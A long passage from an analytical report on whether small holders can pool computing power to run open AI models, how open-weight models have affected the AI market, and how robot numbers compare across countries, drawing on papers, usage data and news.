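Thousands of small holders could in principle pool as much computing power as one large holder. In the running example, 125,000 groups with eight chips each would match the company's million chips, but the world has far fewer universities than that. A smaller pool could still be useful, particularly to people whose own machines cannot hold a large open model and who don't want to depend on a cloud company.

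Small holders can combine their computers in three ways. They can split one model across many distant machines, run a whole copy on each machine and divide up the work, or buy capacity together and lend each other what they are not using.

### One model split across distant machines

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, so several people can run a model together by each holding a few consecutive layers. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a free system that does this over the internet. The user's computer converts the text into lists of numbers and sends them to the machine with the first layers. Each machine runs its layers and sends the result to the next. The last machine sends its result back to the user's computer, which picks the next token and starts another pass. Each machine stores its intermediate results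 for the conversation, so after the first pass only the data for the newest token has to be sent. The user's computer also keeps a record of what it sent, so that if a machine drops out, it can bring a replacement up to date.

Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers owned by individuals and university laboratories in Europe and North America. Together, the servers produced 0.83 tokens a second, or about 1.2 seconds per token. A single machine that kept the model in ordinary memory and loaded it layer by layer would have needed at least 5.5 seconds per token.

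Faster chips help such a chain only up to a point, because each token has to travel round all the machines before the next one can start. With ten machines and 50 milliseconds (ms) for each hop, a trip takes half a second, so one user gets at most two tokens a second even if the chips take no time. The table shows this limit for other chains, in tokens per second.

| Machines in the chain | 1 ms per hop (one building) | 10 ms (one region) | 50 ms (one continent) | 100 ms (between continents) |
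|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 59 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Running Kimi K3 would take at least 59 gaming cards with 24 GB of memory each. If they were spread across a continent, a 1,000-token answer would take about 50 minutes. The chain of machines would also break often, because if each were online 99 per cent of the time, all 59 would be online together only 55 per cent of the time.

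Serving many users at once makes better use of the chain, because the machines can work on other users' tokens while one user's token is travelling. A hundred users who each get two tokens a second receive 200 a second in total. In a test by Borzunov and colleagues with 12 simulated servers and a 100 ms delay, eight simultaneous users each lost only about 20 per cent of their speed, so total output was 6.4 times that of a single user.

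The upload speed of home connections limits the chain's total output. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts that speed at around 60 megabits a second. In DeepSeek-V3, the intermediate result for one token is a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so a 60-megabit link can carry about 520 results a second. Every token's result must cross every link, so the chain cannot produce more tokens than that, however many machines or users it has. Borzunov and colleagues halved the data by sending the numbers at 8 bits, with no noticeable loss of quality. Doing the same here would raise the limit for the whole chain to roughly the 1,070 output tokens a second that each of DeepSeek's own chips averaged.

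Newer systems try to reduce this traffic or keep computing while it is in transit. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, split a 30-billion-parameter Llama model across three machines with one RTX 5090 gaming card each. When the machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, sending data between them took 57 per cent of the running time, compared with 18 per cent inside a data centre. Their system, BloomBee, divides the users into small groups so that a card can compute for one group while another group's data is in transit. It also compresses the data losslessly. With links slowed to 20 megabits a second, it produced 67 tokens a second for 32 requests, or about two each. That was 1.76 times the output of Petals.

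Speculative decoding also reduces the number of trips. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If each trip carries 16 guesses and the large model accepts four tokens, the ten-machine chain on 60-megabit links could give a single user about five tokens a second instead of two. But guesses for many users overload the links. Chen and colleagues found that with 32 requests the technique helped only inside the data centre, and BloomBee switched it off at 500 megabits and below.

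Making the chain longer doesn't help much either. *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), by Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for pooling chips, explains why. Doubling the number of machines doubles the memory for conversations and the number of users they can serve, but it also doubles the number of hops each token makes. Total output grows only if the chips take longer to compute a token than the network takes to pass it on, and over the public internet the network usually takes longer.

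*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a scheduler that favours several short chains over one long one and keeps each chain within a region. The team pooled seven gaming cards in separate data centres about 10 ms apart. With Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the pool handled up to about 0.4 requests a second, or 35,000 a day. This would be enough for a small organisation, but the model is about a ninetieth the size of Kimi K3.

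A more radical design sends a whole passage through the chain at once instead of one token at a time. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) timed such a design and confirmed that each output needed only one trip through the chain. The test used random weights and measured only speed. The method doesn't work with today's open models, because they generate one token after another.

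### A whole copy on each machine

If each machine can hold the entire model, the network matters much less. A coordinator sends out a job, and the machine works on it for minutes or hours and returns only the finished answer. A delay of 100 ms is negligible for a ten-minute job. Machines can also work at different speeds. The *INTELLECT 2 Technical Report* describes such a pool, whose members could generate text for training a model at their own pace on consumer graphics cards.

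Who can take part depends on how much memory their computers have. At 4 bits, Qwen3-32B takes up 16 GB, which fits on a good gaming card, but the largest open models need a server that few households own. Pooled home computers can therefore run very many copies of a modest model, while institutions that pool their servers can run the best open models.

A large public run in 2025 used both approaches. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes how 1,253 chips around the world produced four million worked answers to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1, ran whole on servers with eight H200s or split between two servers with eight older chips each. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) had invited everyone to join, from owners of one gaming card to operators of large clusters, but 92 data-centre servers supplied 736 of the chips.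 Even if the other 517 were all as fast as an RTX 4090, which does about a third as many 8-bit calculations a second as an H100, the servers provided about 80 per cent of the computing power.

### Buying together and lending

Institutions that buy chips together can put them in one building, where the delay between chips is negligible and each chip can produce more. Judging by the LMSYS test that spread DeepSeek-V3's experts over nine servers, eighteen universities with one such server each could get about five times as much output by moving the servers into two rooms with fast networks.

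Governments already do something similar. The European Union and its member states jointly fund supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 chips of the H100's generation. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 73 JUPITERs at the end of 2025.

A state under attack could get help more quickly by borrowing computers than by buying them. Suppose twenty mid-sized states have 10,000 H100e each and agree to lend half to any member under attack. The borrower then has 105,000 instead of 10,000. In a Tullock contest with m = 1 against a laboratory of OpenAI's size, its chance of winning rises from 0.6 per cent to 5.7 per cent. But the agreement works only if the members need help at different times, because if all twenty are attacked at once, each has only its own computers.

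### How much hardware a pool could gather

Epoch AI's world totals leave out gaming cards, so the size of the consumer pool can only be estimated roughly. VoxBooster's *PC Gaming Hardware Statistics 2026* relays market research that puts sales of desktop graphics cards at 11.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, up 36 per cent from about 8.5 million a year earlier. If sales averaged 8.5 million a quarter for five years, people bought 170 million cards. An RTX 4090 is equivalent to about a third of an H100, but a popular cheap card such as the RTX 4060 is closer to a sixteenth. If the average card is equivalent to a tenth, all the cards together come to 17 million H100e, not far below the 20 million H100e of AI chips that manufacturers had sold by then.

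Another estimate, based on power draw, gives a similar figure. Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* quotes Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, as estimating that Fortnite players' hardware draws up to 30 gigawatts. A PC with a cheap card uses about 3 kilowatts per H100e, so 30 gigawatts corresponds to about 10 million H100e. This estimate is generous, because many players use consoles, which would run language models poorly.

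The consumer share is also shrinking. NVIDIA sold $16 billion of gaming products in the year it made $193.7 billion from data centres, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia reports a truly astonishing $193.7 billion in annual data center revenue*. NVIDIA (2026) reported that data centres brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Very little of this hardware would ever join a pool. The best precedent is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. It peaked in 2020, when people joined to help coronavirus research. According to Epoch AI, the peak was 2.43 × 10^18 calculations a second, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. These were mostly 32-bit calculations, of which an H100 can do about 67 trillion a second, so the peak equaled about 36,000 H100s. Dividing by the H100's much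 higher 8-bit speed would give only about 1,200, but the volunteers' cards would also have been faster at 8-bit work.

The table compares several possible pools with OpenAI's estimated 1,743,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The number of universities and the shares lent are assumptions.

| Pool | H100e | OpenAI's H100e for each one in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 36,000 | 48 |
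| 1,000 universities with 500 H100e each, lending a tenth | 50,000 | 35 |
| Twenty mid-sized states, lending half | 100,000 | 17 |
| 1 per cent of gaming cards | 170,000 | 10 |
| Every gaming card | 17 million | 0.1 |

Even 1 per cent would be several times what Folding@home achieved in an emergency, for a cause almost everyone supported. Owners also use their machines for other things and switch them off at night.

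Payment might attract more hardware than goodwill would. Epoch AI values the machines that run Bitcoin at about $30 billion, enough to build a one-gigawatt AI site. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100e, that site would hold roughly 700,000 H100e. However, companies with warehouses full of specialised machines now do most Bitcoin mining, so a pool that pays well may end up with a few large owners again. Prime Intellect has moved in this direction too. By October 2026 it was selling training on chips it manages itself, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, although it still runs a marketplace for other owners' chips.

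### What pooled computing costs

Home computers use more electricity than a data centre for the same calculations. The figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* imply that the chips alone use about 0.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI says cooling and other equipment roughly double that, to about 1.4 kilowatts. PCs with cheap gaming cards need more than twice as much as the data centre total per H100 equivalent.

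Waiting for the network adds much more to the bill. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts. If BloomBee's three cards drew that much throughout, they would use 26 joules per token on 20-megabit links. DeepSeek's chips used about 1.3 joules per token, including overheads, on a model that does similar arithmetic per token. At 26 joules per token, a million tokens would take 7.2 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1.43 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. LMSYS put the whole cost of a million output tokens in a data centre at 20 cents. Cards draw less power while they wait, but even at a third of the rated power, the electricity alone would cost 48 cents.

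The slow links are the main cause of this, because cheap chips can be very economical when they are close together. *MoLink* (2025) calculated that consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 could earn profit margins up to 75 per cent higher than data-centre chips such as the A100. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) compared a server full of powerful graphics cards with the Galaxy, a machine that connects many weaker chips through fast links. The Galaxy produced more tokens per dollar in all 36 set-ups tested. When ordinary network connections replaced the fast links, its output fell by 24 to 67 per cent and it lost its per-dollar advantage in every set-up.

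A city on a tight budget could therefore run a model well on a room full of cheap chips, but it would do much worse with the same chips spread across residents' homes, unless each chip could run a whole copy of the model.

### False results, secrets and free riders

An opponent who wants to spoil an open pool's work can join it like anyone else. The simplest defence is to send each job to several machines and compare the answers. An opponent who controls 10 per cent of the machines will receive both copies of a job 1 per cent of the time if each job is sent twice, and all three copies 0.1 per cent of the time if it is sent three times. But sending every job twice cuts the pool's output to a half, and sending it three times cuts it to a third.

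Prime Intellect used TOPLOC, a method that takes less computing time. Each worker returns a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations along with its answer. A trusted machine then runs the finished text through the model and compares the fingerprints. This is quick because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together, while the worker had to generate them one by one. In SYNTHETIC-2, the check typically took a twenty-fifth of the computing time needed to repeat the work, and the system wrongly penalised honest workers 37 times in four million samples. That figure doesn't measure how many cheats escaped detection, which matters more against a determined opponent.

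Some results, such as a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass a test, are easy to check without a fingerprint. But these checks catch only false claims of success. If a pool is searching software for flaws and a saboteur reports none in its share of the code, no test of that answer can reveal that the saboteur never looked. Jobs like this still need fingerprints or repeated work.

Privacy is harder to protect. Borzunov and colleagues warn that whoever holds the first layers of a split model can reconstruct the user's text, and whoever runs the whole model on one machine can read everything. They suggest using only trusted machines or setting up a private pool. A hospital, for example, could pool its own office computers. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a way to split models across such computers. Chips that keep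 data encrypted while processing it are another option, but users then have to trust the chip maker.

An open pool may also attract more users than contributors. To discourage this, Borzunov and colleagues proposed letting contributors earn points and spend them on faster service. Contributors could also stake points on their answers and lose them to anyone who proved an answer wrong. Points reward people who want to use the pool but offer little to a university that already has a good server, although SYNTHETIC-2 got most of its computing power from machines like that. A contract between institutions, with a fixed contribution from each, is probably more reliable.

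### Who commands a pool and who can stop it

The company can move its million chips to a new task with one instruction, while a thousand universities would each have to agree unless they had given a coordinator authority in advance. Agreement would be harder in a political conflict than it was for Folding@home, because some members would support the other side or fear its revenge. An opponent could also pressure the coordinator. In SYNTHETIC-2, for example, one American company ran the software that assigned jobs to machines around the world.

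A pool also depends on infrastructure that an opponent may control. An internet provider can slow or block its traffic, and a cloud company can switch off the computers that the pool rents from it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries. China and the United States had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Many states could join an alliance only by renting computers from a foreign company or relying on a partner's building, which the partner's government could seize.

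Pools in which each member holds a whole copy of the model withstand disruption best. A university that loses its connection still has the model and can finish its current job. If the model is split across members, one broken link stops it until someone replaces the missing layers. Chip makers normally have little power over chips they have already sold, though they can withhold repairs, software updates and replacements.

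Gomes's own proposals could change that. He wants to keep open weights widely available and prevent misuse through hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running and limits on unapproved computing. Whoever issued the approvals could also shut down a pool. Gomes wants a multilateral body, roughly comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to help govern this system. That would reduce the danger if no single government could control the approvals, but the countries that make the chips would have little reason to give up that control.

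### Which work suits a pool

Pools of home computers work best on large jobs that divide into separate pieces, contain nothing secret and are not urgent. Volunteers could search public contracts for signs of fraud, look for flaws in open-source software or make many attempts at a proof. A modest model on each machine is often enough for these jobs, and if a member drops out, the pool loses only one piece of the work.

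Work that needs the best open models or confidential data belongs on servers that institutions own or share. A newspaper could send leaked accounts to a few trusted newspapers abroad, but not to thousands of strangers. Hospitals that use the same booking program could jointly run a server to search the program for flaws, if the supplier lets them see the code.

A model split across many computers is poorly suited to long tasks for a single agent. An agent that takes 500 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each needs nearly three days at two tokens a second, compared with seven hours at 20. A hospital that has to stop an intruder within minutes can't wait that long, or wait for a committee of universities to approve more chips. It needs some of its own computers already running, and can leave the slower search for flaws to the pool.

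## What happened in the market when strong weights were free

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model close to the best closed ones. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, because investors feared that a cheap model with free weights would reduce demand for chips. But Nvidia's data-centre sales rose by about two thirds over the following year, from $115 billion to $194 billion.

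The market since then is a rough natural experiment. Strong weights have been free for almost two years, while chips and customers have stayed very unevenly spread. On the quality view, closed developers should have lost customers or cut their prices, and on the scale view the money should have gone to the owners of chips. The experiment is rough because nobody can observe a market in which DeepSeek kept R1 closed, and because demand for AI was growing fast for other reasons.

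### Companies that switched

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating why American companies use Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November, using Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model competes with them on price and performance.

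Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. If each job uses 5,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, the total is 1.65 billion tokens a day. Four chips could process that at the rate DeepSeek's service achieved in February 2025. Without a large cluster, it might take 20 chips, or three servers like the university group's. A company therefore needs very little compute to do this kind of work independently of the closed developers.

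DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that was embedded in a larger system would take up to six months. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. Its use of that model became public only when an outside developer recognised it. According to Fortune (2026), the start-up Lindy has reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools altogether for DeepSeek's V4 models.

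The chairmen chose these companies to support a warning, so they are not a representative sample. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is a weak argument about bargaining power. DoorDash's answers suggest that switching models is usually easy. A downloaded model also keeps working whatever its developer does, so the customer depends on the developer only for the next version.

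Nobody can measure this kind of use well. Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so their use doesn't show up in any developer's sales. Bot Mutiny cites a figure from the chairmen's report that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one download can serve millions of customers and an automated test may download the same file hundreds of times.

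### Usage shares on OpenRouter

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models for a small fee. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used its records for May to September 2025. Open models processed about 21 per cent of the tokens but earned about 4 per cent of the revenue, because they cost about 84 per cent less than closed models, weighted by use. They scored about 90 per cent as high on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions.

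Open models' share of tokens has since more than tripled. Tunguz, a venture investor, put it at 69 per cent in June 2026, counting only models he could identify as open or closed. A chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, shows that Chinese models' share of American companies' OpenRouter tokens rose from under 10 per cent in early 2025 to about 58 per cent in July 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most used models in the week to 22 November were Chinese.

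| Period | What the figure counts on OpenRouter | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | Open models' share of tokens | 21% |
| May–September 2025 | Open models' share of revenue | 4% |
| June 2026 | Open models' share of tokens, among models identified as open or closed | 69% |
| July 2026 | Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens | 58% |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | Six leading Chinese models' share of all tokens | 53% |

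The Chinese and open shares are not the same thing, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

OpenRouter also leaves out most of the market, including people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot directly, large customers with their own contracts, and anyone who runs a model on private servers, as Airbnb does with Qwen. Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter handled around 1 per cent of the market or less. In November 2025 it processed 7.2 trillion tokens a week, which OpenAI alone would have processed in about nine hours by Epoch's central estimate for that year. It also attracts people who want to compare models. Nagle and Yue reasoned that this would exaggerate the use of open models, which made the small share they found more striking, but it also makes the large share in 2026 less impressive.

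Closed models can lose share while their business grows. OpenRouter's traffic grew 29-fold in the year to November 2026. The three American models among the nine most used processed 19.2 trillion tokens in a week, 2.7 times what the entire platform had processed a year earlier. Much of the growth in the use of open models must have come from work that nobody had previously paid to run on closed models.

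Revenue has probably shifted towards open models less than token use has. If open tokens still cost a sixth as much as closed ones, a 69 per cent share of tokens would bring in about 26 per cent of revenue. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) says that premium vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times more, which would cut that revenue share to between 7 and 18 per cent. Yicai Global also says that foreign rivals remain strong where customers pay for high-value tasks.

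### Why customers paid six times as much

Nagle and Yue found many cases in which customers paid more for a model that scored lower. Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75 per cent to 67 on GPQA and by 52 to 46 on a programming test. Qwen cost 18 cents per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. After adjusting for price and test scores, they found that open models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than closed ones. If everyone had switched whenever an open model was both better and cheaper, average prices would have fallen by about 70 per cent. A fall of that size across the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025, would have saved customers $24.8 billion.

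That estimate assumes the tests measured what customers were buying, which is doubtful for Anthropic, the largest seller. In one week of September 2025 it took about 60 per cent of the revenue in Nagle and Yue's data. Tunguz (2025) found that programming made up 60 per cent of the use of its models on OpenRouter. The programming test in Nagle and Yue's study consists of contest puzzles, and they distinguish it from tests of work on real software. A company that paid for Claude to repair a large program may have been getting something the scores didn't capture. Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons for customers' choices, including the cost of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, and say their data cannot separate these.

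How much power closed-model developers would lose to open weights depends on which explanation is right. If closed models were better in ways the tests missed, their developers were earning money from quality and would lose that income if equally good weights were published. If customers stayed out of habit or trust, the developers would keep much of their position even if the published weights were identical. Use of open models grew rapidly in 2026, which suggests that some of the reluctance to switch was temporary, though the models also improved.

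### What an alternative is worth to people who never use it

A customer can gain from an open model without switching to it. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a hospital and costs a closed developer $10 to do. If the hospital has no alternative and the two sides split the $90 gain equally, the price is $55. Now suppose an open model can do the job slightly less well, so the result is worth $90, and a host charges $15 for it. The hospital would gain $75 by switching, so the closed developer cannot charge more than $25. If they split the remaining $15 gain equally, the price is $17.50. The hospital saves $37.50 and stays with the closed developer, so the open model's market share is zero.

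Usage shares can therefore miss countervailing power completely. Prices are better evidence, but they only partly support the idea that open models restrained closed developers. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 per cent in June 2025, and in November Anthropic priced its new Opus model at a third of the previous one's price. But closed developers also compete with each other, and Meta set off a price war in 2026 with a closed model. Nagle and Yue found that prices within a family of models mostly stayed the same during the summer of 2025. They think open models probably hold closed prices down, but they did not measure the effect.

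They did estimate that users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025 without them. That is only 1.0 to 3.5 per cent of the market, because cheap closed models could do much of the same work. The estimate assumes that closed models' prices would have stayed the same. If closed developers would otherwise have charged 10 per cent more, open models also saved those developers' customers about $3.4 billion, nearly three times the top of the direct estimate. Nobody knows whether 10 per cent is too high or too low.

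Closed developers' revenue kept growing despite any pressure on prices. Nagle and Yue used estimates that put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of $10 billion in May 2025 and $12 billion in July. Li and Bye's projection implies combined revenue of about $200 billion a year for the leading developers at the end of 2026. Free weights evidently did not stop customers from spending far more on closed models.

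### Popular models without enough chips

On 19 July 2026, days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026), requests over 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and nearly reached the limit of its computer clusters. Moonshot reserved its existing capacity for current subscribers and promised to reopen subscriptions gradually as new chips arrived. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) links the shortage to China's wider difficulty in getting AI chips.

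DeepSeek also ran short of servers after releasing R1, and in February 2025 it stopped letting business customers add credit to their accounts for almost three weeks. When it resumed sales, it offered discounts of up to 75 per cent during the Chinese night, which moved some demand to hours when its chips were less busy. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes the leading Chinese laboratories as constantly complaining about limited compute.

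Both companies had a model that customers wanted and still had to turn some customers away. This supports the scale view, at least for anyone who wants to compete by serving millions of people. Airbnb's workload, which needs only a few servers, is a much smaller problem. The shortages also limit how much open models help customers bargain. A hospital can threaten to leave its closed-model supplier only if some host has room for it, and if thousands of customers left at once, the price of renting chips would rise.

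### Who earns from a free model

When a developer runs short of chips, other companies can serve its published weights. In 2025, 16 hosts on OpenRouter offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, so customers gained little from the choice. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

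Competition between hosts benefits customers but makes it hard for a developer to recover the cost of training. On one day in February 2025, DeepSeek's chips cost $87,072. The company calculated that it would have taken in $562,027 that day if it had sold every token at R1's full price. Its actual revenue was much lower, because it gave away its app and charged less for other models and at night. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state funds and subsidised computing help to cover.

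Even OpenRouter earns less per token as open models spread. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent between March and July 2026, while Chinese open models grew to more than half of its traffic. The owners of chips are in a better position, because every host needs hardware. Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter of 2026 were $89.0 billion, two and a half times Nagle and Yue's estimate of the whole market for model access in 2025. Most of those chips went to companies that train or serve closed models, so open weights explain only part of the sales.

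Interconnects expects the closed laboratories to become an oligopoly like today's cloud companies. It expects open models to generate more total value, but spread across many firms. Small firms could then prosper without any of them becoming strong enough to restrain a laboratory.

Open-source software companies had a similar problem with Amazon. Elastic developed Elasticsearch, a free program for searching large collections of data, and in 2015 Amazon began selling it as a service on its cloud. In 2021 Elastic changed its licence to stop cloud companies from doing this. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and continued developing it as OpenSearch. MongoDB, a database company, had changed its licence in 2018, and within months Amazon launched a database that worked with programs written for MongoDB's. Both companies survived, and MongoDB now earns most of its revenue from its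 own hosted service. That service runs on computers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the cloud companies are paid even when customers choose MongoDB's service over theirs.

If a developer of open models stops publishing, its last free model goes out of date faster than a database program would, which gives the developer an advantage that Elastic lacked. Amazon's programmers could keep improving Elasticsearch because they had the source code. A cloud company can adapt published weights, but it has to pay for a large training run to replace them with a much better model.

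### Developers that close their models

Some developers have already pulled back from open weights. Meta closed its main line of models in April 2026, then published a large model in October but kept its best one closed. Alibaba has published many Qwen models, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that other people have made more than 100,000 adaptations of them. But Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, closed at its launch in September 2025.

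A developer can also publish weights but limit who may use them for free. Meta's early Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A licence that charges only the biggest companies could spread power more evenly than a fully free one, since the university group would still pay nothing.

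*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) gives a reason to expect more retreats from openness. It fits a model of developers' decisions about openness to data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must have been counting on later gains. A company that stops expecting those gains, or needs money sooner, has good reason to close its next model.

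Some developers have become more open. OpenAI published open weights in August 2025, after years of keeping its main models closed, and DeepSeek has been publishing more of its serving software. Even if a developer stops releasing weights, people can keep using those they have already downloaded. Airbnb could keep summarising support calls with today's Qwen for years, but a company that needed each new advance would soon have to return to a closed supplier.

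### Bargaining power and coercion

The market data come from conditions in which customers could leave and sellers wanted their money. Free weights then gave many companies a real alternative, and at least some of them used it. Closed developers' revenue still grew, which is consistent with this because customers can gain bargaining power and still buy more.

Coercion depends on what someone can do to people who haven't agreed to deal with them. OpenRouter counts a million tokens used for refund requests the same as a million used to break into a bank. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that in the autumn of 2026 an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The tokens for such an attack would be a tiny share of a week's 210 trillion, however much damage the attack did. A state's use of a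 model on its own chips to watch its citizens wouldn't appear in the records at all.

Market share is also a poor guide to what a company could do in a conflict. Suppose a laboratory loses half its customers to open models. Its revenue falls, and it may eventually have to give up some of its rented chips, but at first it has more idle computing power, which it can use for anything its contracts and the law allow.

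A customer's ability to leave still matters when a government interferes with supply. When the United States limited the distribution of Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, companies that relied on them had to find replacements, while companies running downloaded weights on their own servers could keep using them.

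## Robots, data and capital

A model running on a company's own servers can act only through computers. If it designs a better electric motor, a person or a machine still has to wind the copper, fit the magnets and run the motor until it fails. People who do that work can refuse, ask for more money, or tell a journalist what they are building. A company with a million chips needs their cooperation as much as a university group does. Capable robots would remove this restraint, as would machines that replaced soldiers and officials.

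### Where the robots are

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, which brought the number in use to 5 million.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
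|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States, nearly the reverse of the tenfold US lead in AI compute that Heim reports. The world can also run far more copies of an AI model than it has robots. OpenAI's chips could have run an estimated 87 million copies of DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2025, or 17 for every industrial robot on Earth. Most of those robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, so a better language model doesn't turn them into general workers.

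Humanoid robots could be more flexible, because they can in principle use tools and rooms designed for people. Nobody knows exactly how many there are. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites another firm's count of 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September. That is under 1 per cent of the number of industrial robots in use.

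Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 the Chinese companies Agibot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while the American companies Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

Few of these machines seem to do useful physical work yet. In April, IDC (2026), a market research company, found that over 85 per cent of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, but "commercial" may include greeting visitors in a showroom. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reported in October that most humanoids were still in laboratories and showrooms. BMW, Hyundai and Tesla have put some in their factories,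 but *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that several economists and robotics researchers doubt the promised gains in efficiency. No robot can yet reliably do a whole load of laundry, according to Robohub (2026).

Drones are further along, because flying to a point is much easier than folding a towel. In the war in Ukraine, some small drones use onboard software to stay on a target after jamming cuts the operator's radio link. Ukraine builds millions of small drones a year, largely from cheap commercial parts, although its opponent is much bigger and richer. Following a target takes only a small model on a cheap chip, so a data centre full of spare chips adds little to each drone. But people still have to launch and repair the drones, and many of the parts come from China.

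### Robots that build robots

Forethought argues that the number of robots could eventually grow very quickly. In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases. First, AI directs human workers who use existing machines. Then robots and automated factories become able to build more of themselves without human help. Finally, machines manufacture things with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week.

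Suppose robots can double their number every year, and two countries have equal starting stocks but one begins doubling three years earlier. The earlier country will have eight times as many robots as the other for as long as both keep doubling. If robots double every week, a three-week head start gives the same lead. The starting stock also matters, because a country with nine times as many robots can begin a little over three doubling periods late and still match its rival. This is one way a country could have the best AI and still lose the industrial race, a possibility that Davidson and MacAskill raise for a democracy competing with an authoritarian state.

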